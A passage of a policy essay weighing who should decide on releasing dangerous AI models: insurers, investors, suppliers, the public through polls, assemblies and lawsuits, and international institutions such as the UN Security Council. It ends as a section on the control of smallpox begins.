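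Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access to the model itself. A guarantee from the builder alone would offer little protection, because the June order cut off foreign users regardless of what Anthropic had promised them. The home state would have to sign too, and it will want something in return. Nugraha suggests that countries of the Global South bargain together and share early warnings, in what he calls a Digital Non-Aligned Movement. A joint testing institute might help them most, since Britain seems to have owed much of its early access to its institute's ability to find faults that a builder wanted to know about. But even this may not be enough, since Business Standard's source says that the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

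## The case for investors, insurers and customers

Investors, insurers, suppliers and customers don't need jurisdiction over a builder to refuse to do business with it. A reinsurer in Munich can decline to cover an American AI company, a Norwegian fund can sell its shares, and a hospital in Nairobi can cancel its subscription. Each can act without waiting for a legislature or persuading the others. If one fund is too cautious, the builder can raise money from another, so a mistaken refusal does less damage than a mistaken government ban.

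They also lose money when they are wrong. An official usually keeps her salary whether she wrongly stops a useful model or lets a dangerous one through. An insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates a risk, and loses business to competitors if it overestimates one. This gives insurers a reason to look for faults that a builder would rather not find. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit.

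But an insurer only has to pay claims under the policies it sold. If a model harms people who have no policy and can't sue a policyholder, the insurer loses nothing.

### What insurers have refused

The clearest refusal so far came from American insurers. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote three exclusions for generative AI. They took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to products and completed work. Each insurer chooses whether to use them. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already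 on thousands of CGL policies*).

Ordinary businesses buy these policies to cover claims from other people. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient a wrong answer that injures someone, and the clinic's policy has the exclusion, the clinic has to pay. It might stop using the chatbot, but the builder can keep selling it to everyone else. Refusing to cover a loss is much less than refusing a capability. No exclusion is known to have changed a model's release.

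Builders have trouble insuring themselves too. Munich Re offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers lack reliable data on past incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high, according to EconoFact. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

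The builders released their models anyway. A driver who can't get insurance has to leave her car at home because the law requires insurance, but no such law applies to AI models.

More insurance would not necessarily make builders more careful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways of verifying clients' security. An insurer that can't check whether a client has become safer can raise everyone's premiums but can't reward careful clients. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, which would at least give insurers some data.

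### Votes, contracts and supplies

Shareholders can refuse by voting, though they have mostly asked for reports. In February 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, that the company report on how it obtains and uses data for AI. A proposal to withhold a particular model might not reach the ballot, because American securities rules generally let companies leave out proposals about their ordinary business. Most proposals that pass are only advisory.

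Large funds have more votes but often still lose. Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned about $50 billion of Microsoft shares, said it would support a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. It also opposed reappointing the chief executive, Satya Nadella, as chairman. The proposal failed and Nadella remained chairman. The votes at Apple and Microsoft were not intended to change a release and did not do so.

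Customers can attach conditions to what they buy. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require in their contracts that language models give truthful and ideologically neutral answers. The Pentagon's demand for Claude without Anthropic's two restrictions was a much harsher procurement condition. Neither condition kept a model off the market. The Pentagon was using its money to push for fewer limits on a capability, so buyers' pressure does not always favour caution.

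Anthropic is also quite exposed to customers leaving. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of the company's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. So far, customers seem to have cared more about how well the models work than about whether they are dangerous. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. A bank that drops a model because it writes poor code has made a sensible decision about its own work, but it hasn't judged whether the model is too dangerous for the world.

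Suppliers have refused too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

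Payment companies had more success with Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models. In May 2025 the site banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. The ban changed which models people could easily get. But Civitai was a small company that couldn't do without card payments. A leading AI developer is a far more valuable customer, so its suppliers have much more to lose by refusing it.

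### Why prices understate a global harm

Even well-informed investors can gain from a release that leaves the world worse off. Suppose releasing a model would add $20 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so if the company's gain is the only other effect, the release makes the world $80 billion worse off on average.

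The owners see it differently because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If the disaster happens, they lose the company, which is worth $1 trillion, and other people bear the remaining $9 trillion. The owners' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, against a gain of $20 billion, so they come out $10 billion ahead on average. Releasing the model could make financial sense for them even if they knew all the probabilities.

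The incentive is even weaker for the worst outcomes, because an investor who correctly predicted that AI would kill everyone would have no way to collect. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

The case for giving investors influence is stronger for large funds, because they own a small part of almost every company. Suppose that a fund in the same invented example owns 1% of every listed company, and that a disaster would cause $3 trillion of damage to companies other than the builder. The fund would gain $200 million from the release. In a disaster it would lose 1% of $4 trillion, the total including the builder's own loss, which is $40 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected loss is $400 million, so it should vote against the release, even though an investor who owned only the builder's shares would vote for it. But the fund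 still has no financial reason to count damage to people and public services outside its portfolio.

### Insurance, bonds and strict liability

A government could try to correct this with strict liability, which would make the builder pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. But strict liability wouldn't give the builder any more money to pay them with. The owners in the example already lose everything in a disaster, so the rule wouldn't change their decision.

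A bond has a similar weakness. The builder would deposit money before a release and get it back if nothing went wrong. This would set aside some money for victims and stop the owners from paying it out to themselves first. But if the bond comes out of the company's own assets, it adds nothing to the $1 trillion the owners could already lose.

Compulsory insurance brings in outside money. If premiums reflected the risk, the release would remain worthwhile for the company in the example until it had to buy more than $1 trillion of cover, 20,000 times the limit of Munich Re's policy. A lower legal requirement would help with ordinary accidents but leave the incentive to take catastrophic risks largely in place. If the law required the full amount, nobody could release the model. This would in effect be a government ban, although the refusal would come from insurers.

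Nuclear power has already had this problem. The United States caps reactor operators' liability for an accident and requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Japan made its operators strictly liable without limit. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the operator, Tepco, could not pay the compensation alone. The state lent it the money and took control of the company, so the public paid much of the bill up front even though Tepco's liability was unlimited.

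The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable disaster the company had risked. This would make the owners pay while the company still has money. But it would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe, and the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which nobody knows.

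Some people in the industry want the US government to act as a backstop. This would help victims if the terms were generous, but it would move the loss from shareholders to American taxpayers and make developers less careful unless they paid a proper price for the guarantee. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that AI developers should need a federal licence before selling shares to the public, including an authority to pause training or deployment that overrides any supply contract. A purely financial remedy seems unlikely to be enough for damage on the scale of the example.

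### Whether committed capital can refuse

Anthropic's share offering was an unusually good test of whether investors would refuse. The company told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that safeguards could fail. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later it sold about 980 million shares, rather than the planned 825 million, at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

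Investors may have thought the danger was remote, or trusted Anthropic more than its competitors. They may also have reasoned like the owners in the invented example. We can't tell which from the price, but the warnings evidently didn't stop the sale.

An investor's refusal matters most before the company has the money. Selling Anthropic shares now passes them to another investor and takes no money from the company, though heavy selling would make it more expensive to raise money later. Public shareholders also have little voting power, because the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that some business partners hold shares that generally carry no vote. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to withhold or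 release a model.

Anthropic's contracts put more pressure on it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. About $213.8 billion is less firm, because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits.

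Anthropic can probably afford a pause of several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, and it could keep selling its older models. A long refusal would be much harder because about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and the company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. New models matter a great deal to that growth because more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

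On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure, though nobody outside the company can enforce this promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the new money strengthened his resolve. That is reasonable, because a company with plenty of cash can wait longer. Anthropic had also told investors that it might delay or withhold a model even if doing so hurt its competitive position, so they could hardly claim to be surprised by a pause.

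The promise may soon be tested. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Chip and cloud companies could in theory do more than shareholders, because a builder can't train or run a model without them. But they have invested their own money in Anthropic's growth. Google and Amazon, two of its main suppliers, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the lease payments on equipment for Anthropic and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic defaults, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A supplier that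 refused Anthropic would risk losing a customer and lowering the value of its own investment, and Broadcom would also risk having to pay on its guarantee.

### Whose refusal the market counts

A customer who refuses to buy a model needs no mandate, because she is deciding only for herself. The same is true of an insurer that declines to cover the builder or a fund that declines to invest. Each is free to refuse but has no right to decide what anyone else may buy. If a government made insurance compulsory, however, an insurer's refusal would come close to a legal power over the builder, and people would reasonably want to know why it had refused and how to appeal.

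Influence in the market also follows wealth. A fund with $50 billion in a company can get a meeting with its directors. A nurse in Nairobi with no savings can't, though an attack on her hospital may harm her far more than it harms the fund. Information about AI's risks goes mainly to investors too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The nurse could read it, but with no shares to sell or subscription to cancel, she still couldn't put market pressure on the company.

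## The case for the public

The case for the public rests on the affected-interests principle, which holds that people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under this principle, a nurse in Nairobi would have a say in whether an AI developer releases a dangerous model, even though she can't vote in American elections.

A maxim from Roman law holds that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) states the modern intuition: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." Without a say, a person has to live with forces she can hardly control.

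For AI, the argument runs as follows:

- People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.
- A decision to release or withhold a model that can break into common software significantly affects nearly everyone, including people who never use it.
- Most of these people have no say now, whether through companies, governments or markets.
- Therefore most of the world has a claim to a say that it doesn't yet have.

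This argument applies to only a few capabilities. A model that writes slightly better advertisements doesn't significantly affect a nurse in Nairobi, so she has no claim to a say over its release. The argument also doesn't favour refusal. If she wants a model that could protect her hospital, she has the same claim to a say as someone who fears that model.

### Who counts as affected

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) showed how hard it is to say who should vote under the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Suppose a vote will decide whether a company publishes a model's parameters. Publication would expose a hospital in Lisbon to new attackers, but the hospital may notice no difference if the parameters stay private. Its staff would then have a right to vote only if the vote favored publication, and that result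 depends on who votes.

Goodin escapes this circle by including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. But the possible outcomes depend on which options are on the agenda, and the agenda depends on who sets it. So he also has to include everyone who could be affected by any option that might come up. He concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

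For most decisions this seems absurd. A city council choosing a bus timetable could instead spend its money on something that affects Peru, but hardly anyone thinks Peruvians should vote on the timetable. Goodin accepts the conclusion as an ideal and looks for workable substitutes, such as compensating outsiders. Other philosophers take the conclusion as a reason to reject the principle.

A capability that affects the whole world largely avoids this problem. Almost everybody depends on a hospital, a bank or a power grid that runs on common software, so we know roughly who has a stake before anyone decides. The principle is a poor way to set boundaries between groups of voters, but a global capability doesn't require such boundaries. The main people left out are those not yet born, who can't vote but will live with any open-weight model that a builder publishes now.

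Philosophers also disagree about whether everyone should have an equal say. Torbjörn Tännsjö says in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that if democracy is a way of adding up interests, each person's influence should be proportional to their stake. Angell and Huseby (2020) also defend weighted votes in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. Weighting would favour a patient on a ventilator over a healthy person with little to lose. But an investor with billions in Anthropic also has a lot at stake, so weighting could return influence to the people who already have most of it, unless survival counted for far more than profit.

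### A vote, a hearing or compensation

In 1974, Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that being affected by someone's choice always gives a person a right to share in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

A builder could fairly say the same about withholding its model. The comparison fits a release much less well, because a release can expose strangers to attacks they did nothing to provoke.

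David Miller, in his 2009 article "Democracy's Domain", objected that voting works best among people who trust one another and expect to keep making decisions together. Someone who loses today accepts the result because she may win next time and thinks the others will treat her fairly. The world's eight billion people have little of this trust in one another. On this view, a country should consider foreigners' interests but doesn't have to give them votes.

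Arash Abizadeh, another political theorist, relies on coercion instead of effects. He argued in 2008 that a state owes a democratic say to everyone it coerces, including foreigners it turns away at the border. Miller replied that a border guard only prevents a person from doing one thing, whereas coercion forces her to do something. Neither version would help the nurse much, because a company that releases a model doesn't order her to do anything, and a government that cuts off her access only closes one option. But she can't opt out of an attack on her hospital any more than she could opt out of a law, so it seems odd that only the law would give her a claim to a say.

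Whether a hearing and compensation are enough depends on the harm. If a model helps a criminal steal patients' records, compensation will help the hospital recover. Compensation is little use after a catastrophe, when many victims would be dead and nobody may be able to pay. People who face irreparable harm therefore have the strongest claim to share in making the decision.

### What people say in surveys

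Politico commissioned one of the most direct recent polls on refusal. From 13 to 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents could favour pausing AI development, because AI was already advanced enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continuing it, because it would bring significant benefits.

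Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose the pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. The pause led in every country polled but had a majority only in Britain, where it exceeded 50% by less than the 2.2-point margin of error.

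The timing may have raised these numbers, because the poll began the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing down. The choice between a pause and benefits also left out what other countries would do. Asked separately about competition, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In several countries, by contrast, more people accepted falling behind for safety than rejected it (topontiki.gr, *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο*, 2026).

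Americans agree more about the speed of AI development than about stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

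The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found stronger support when it asked a different question. In its October 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A pause with that condition is easier to support than one with no stated end, and the institute had a campaign to promote. That month it also organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

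The statement's second condition would give the public a real role, since scientists alone could not lift the ban. But it doesn't define the public or specify how strong the support has to be. Counting only Americans would leave out about 96% of the people the technology would affect, and counting everyone would require finding out what people around the world think.

Opinion elsewhere seems different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew Research Center survey, also of 37 countries, found concern especially widespread in rich countries. In an earlier Public First poll of more than 18,000 people, which included Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria,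 just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). So we can't assume that the six-country majority for caution, if it is one, represents the world.

Many people also haven't made up their minds. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 41% to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Dessewffy concludes that people want rules more than bans. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) similarly reports that in an 11-country survey in 2024, a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

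These surveys give governments good reason to regulate AI, but they are much less useful for deciding about a single capability, because their questions were about AI in general. Someone who wants AI to slow down might still want her hospital to have Mythos Preview. A model that breaks into power stations might horrify people who like ChatGPT.

### Voting on a building

American voters got a more direct say in November 2026, although the subject was data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states (other counts go as high as 45) and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

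The limits varied a great deal. Many applied only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts of electricity, and some lasted only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it.

The electorates were often small. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that campaigners in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, qualified for the ballot with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed. In Sunbury, another Ohio city, with fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% of voters backed a ban that blocked a $2 billion Amazon data centre.

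Sunbury's voters decided whether a large building could stand in Sunbury, not what any model running in it might do. The same computers can train a model that finds new medicines or one that attacks banks, and a 25-megawatt limit applies equally to both. If Amazon builds in another state instead, the model will still exist, and a hospital in Sunbury will be just as exposed to it.

The voters' reasons were mostly local too. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), names rising electricity bills, a vulnerable grid and a demand for local control. We can't infer what residents think of an AI capability from how they vote on a data centre, because someone who uses Claude every day could reasonably vote against it, and someone who fears AI could vote for it because the town needs the tax revenue.

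If enough towns refused, computing would become scarcer and every builder would have to slow down. But the refusals would hold back medical research as well as hacking, and companies could build abroad. They would also help companies that already have data centres. *National Law Review* says that rents at existing sites may rise as new ones become harder to build.

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from IHRB, an organisation that works on business and human rights, traces both the data-centre protests and the unease about restricted models to the same failure: the people affected have little influence over the decision. It is right about the grievance, but the remedies differ. A town can negotiate an enforceable agreement with a company about water, jobs and noise, but it cannot sign one for the whole world about hacking.

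Elections for Congress connect the issues of data centres and AI development better than the ballot measures do. Crowell & Moring report that William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. As a member of Congress, he can vote on AI capabilities, though many of his voters may have chosen him because they were concerned about their electricity bills.

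### The Saami Council and the Harvard balloon

In 2021, opponents of a technology meant for the whole planet stopped a local test of it. Harvard's SCoPEx project was studying whether reflective particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth. Its researchers planned to fly a balloon from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing any particles.

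The Saami Council brings together organisations of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. In February 2021, it and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to demand that Harvard cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* says that the technology risked catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off that year's flight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

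Unlike the voters in Sunbury, the Council objected to what the technology might eventually do. The test balloon would have carried no particles and would hardly have disturbed any reindeer. The Council had no legal power to stop the flight, but the space corporation could decline to host it. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021) points out that the Swedish state owned the corporation. Environmental groups had also objected, so the Council wasn't solely responsible for stopping the flight.

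It is less clear whom the Council represented. There are probably fewer than 100,000 Saami. The Council's members are organisations, and the Saami also elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The Council had good standing to demand a hearing about a flight from the Saami homeland. However, the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* says there were no acceptable reasons for conducting the project "in Sweden or elsewhere", and nobody elsewhere had asked the Council to decide for them.

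Cooling the planet would affect billions of people. A farmer in Bangladesh might fear that it would disrupt the monsoon, or might want scientists to find out whether it could save her crops from the heat. The peer-reviewed article *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) notes that Indigenous peoples are among the most vulnerable to both climate change and any side effects of geoengineering. That is a strong reason to hear them early, but nobody heard the farmer, who is also vulnerable.

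An AI builder would probably be harder to stop this way than a university group, which depends on its reputation and the goodwill of its hosts. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing has many sites and much stronger reasons to move to another one.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot, so that they resemble the population better than activists or lobbyists do. The members hear from experts, discuss the question for days or weeks, and make recommendations. This gives them more time to learn about the subject than survey respondents, who answer in seconds.

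The Global Assembly of 2021 tried this with the whole world, on the climate and ecological crisis. The organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places, and local groups recruited several candidates near each one. A second lottery then chose 100 members to match the world's population by sex, age, education, region and views on climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

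A hundred people can show roughly how world opinion divides, but not what each country thinks. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so if the organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole world, the chance of drawing no Kenyans would be about 50% (0.993^100). A larger assembly would help, though 1,000 members would find discussion much harder.

The governments in Glasgow had not promised to do anything with the declaration, and it had no visible effect on what they agreed. Assemblies have had more influence when someone with power had committed to responding. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and voters repealed the ban the next year. France's climate convention of 150 citizens had less effect. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government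 and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for AI. Even ten times the French budget would be less than one day's share of the computing payments Anthropic owes over the coming year.

Assemblies on AI have so far been modest, and none is known to have had a say over whether a builder could release a particular model. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents chosen by lot for three weekends on the future of AI in Europe, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act. In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for several hundred people in the United States and India on how AI agents should behave. Companies including Meta supported the forum and could use the results as they liked.

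An assembly would be badly suited to that decision anyway. The Global Assembly took 11 weeks, while the US government's ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The members would also need to see evidence about unfixed flaws, and with 100 members from dozens of countries, a leak would be likely.

An assembly could do better by settling the standards in advance. Its members could consider how likely a catastrophe has to be before a builder must hold a model back, or whether hospitals should get access before banks. These questions depend more on values than on secret evidence, and 11 weeks is not too long to spend on them. The organisers would still have a lot of influence because they choose the question and the experts, so a company shouldn't run an assembly about its own models.

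### Suing over a danger to everyone

Unlike an assembly, a court can order somebody to stop. In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, tried to get such an order against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared its experiments might destroy the Earth. They sued in Hawaii because American agencies had helped pay for the collider.

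According to a law journal article by Tan, the US government argued that Sancho had no personal injury, since any harm that reached him from Geneva would first have to destroy the whole world. The argument points to a real difficulty for plaintiffs, because American courts require them to have suffered a particular injury and the end of the world would harm everyone.

The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal for lack of standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), but its reasons differed from the government's. To have standing, a plaintiff needs a credible injury, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a realistic chance that winning would help. Wagner had only a "speculative fear of future harm". The American government also did not control CERN, the European organisation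 that ran the collider, so a ruling against the government would not have helped him.

The judges therefore didn't hold that a danger can be too widely shared for anyone to sue over it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court had accepted that people can sue over a widely shared injury if it is concrete enough. But it is hard to show a concrete injury from a catastrophe that has never happened. A court may call the fear speculative beforehand, and the catastrophe may leave no court to hear a case afterwards. So nobody may be able to sue over a risk that everyone shares, even though the legal reason isn't that everyone shares it.

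Someone who sued an American builder to stop the release of an AI model would have one advantage over Wagner, because an American court could give the builder orders. She would have more trouble with causation. The *Sancho* judges required an injury that wasn't due to a third party's independent action, and the harm from a hacking model usually comes from a hacker. She would also need to name a law that the release would break.

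A customer who loses access to a model is in a better position to sue. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the Fable 5 shutdown, could at least point to its own disrupted business. American standing rules therefore make a refusal easier to challenge than a release, although the people a release endangers may have far more to lose.

Congress could reduce this imbalance. *Crowell & Moring* describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue AI developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. The bills would help a hospital after an attack, and the prospect of damages might make developers more careful, but they wouldn't let the hospital ask a judge to stop a release beforehand.

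Other legal systems let more people sue. India's Supreme Court has long heard public-interest petitions from people who have suffered no injury themselves, so an Indian citizen might get a hearing on a dangerous model before anyone had misused it. The court could then restrict the model's use in India, but it would have little power over a developer in San Francisco, and the Indian government would need American consent to sue the United States.

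## The case for international institutions

Judges and officials generally can't give orders to AI developers in other countries, so governments can get further by making binding agreements with one another. If the United States and China promised each other to prevent the release of a certain capability, developers in either country could no longer argue that their foreign rivals would go ahead anyway, and neither government could drop the promise without wronging the other.

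A body open to every state could also claim to act for the people of more than one country. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in November 2026 that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, but its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as America's. UN Secretary-General António Guterres insists that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents everyone.

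An international body can include every country and still be useless, corrupt or cruel, so universal membership alone doesn't give people enough reason to accept its decisions.

### What would make a global institution legitimate

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more demanding test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often can't afford to say no. They also think it unrealistic to require global democracy, since there is no worldwide electorate. On their standard, an institution is legitimate to the extent that:

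- democratic states continue to consent to it;
- it doesn't persist in violating basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that people couldn't get without it, and no practical alternative would do much better;
- it follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it announces;
- it gives outsiders enough reliable information to check its performance, and lets them challenge its goals.

These conditions are matters of degree, and an institution can satisfy them without being perfectly just. An institution can also fail them even if every country is a member. For example, the UN's oil-for-food programme for Iraq was not doing what the UN said it was doing. An official inquiry found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments from companies under the programme.

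### What the United Nations can lawfully do

Only the Security Council can give orders to every UN member, because all 193 agree in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Once it has found a threat to international peace, it can require sanctions or authorise force. It usually acts against a particular country, but its Resolution 1540 applies to every state. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires states to pass laws against private persons acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control materials that could help make them. No national parliament had to approve the resolution, and some governments objected that the Council's 15 members had legislated for all the other states.

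UN Security Council Resolution 1540 may already cover a few AI models. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that appears on a national control list and could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the United States listed the parameters of a model that could help design biological weapons, one could reasonably argue that the resolution obliges the United States to keep them from terrorists. Nobody seems to have tested this argument.

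A new Security Council resolution could go further and require every state to stop its companies from releasing models that can break into power stations without human help. It would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The veto is a serious obstacle because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Council can bind Kenya or Brazil over their objections, but not the United States or China, where a refusal would matter most. If both agreed, the Council could still extend their agreement to every country whose companies might catch up later.

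The General Assembly includes every UN member state but can mostly only make recommendations. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did for the court's 2025 opinion on climate change. It could ask whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers AI. The United States couldn't veto the request, and although the opinion wouldn't bind anyone, a country that can't sue could cite it as an authority.

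### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, is the longest-running case of international control over a single dangerous thing. The last person to die of it was Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school, in 1978. Investigators traced the outbreak to a laboratory in the same building. Two years later the World Health Assembly, in which every member state of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a vote, declared the disease eradicated.

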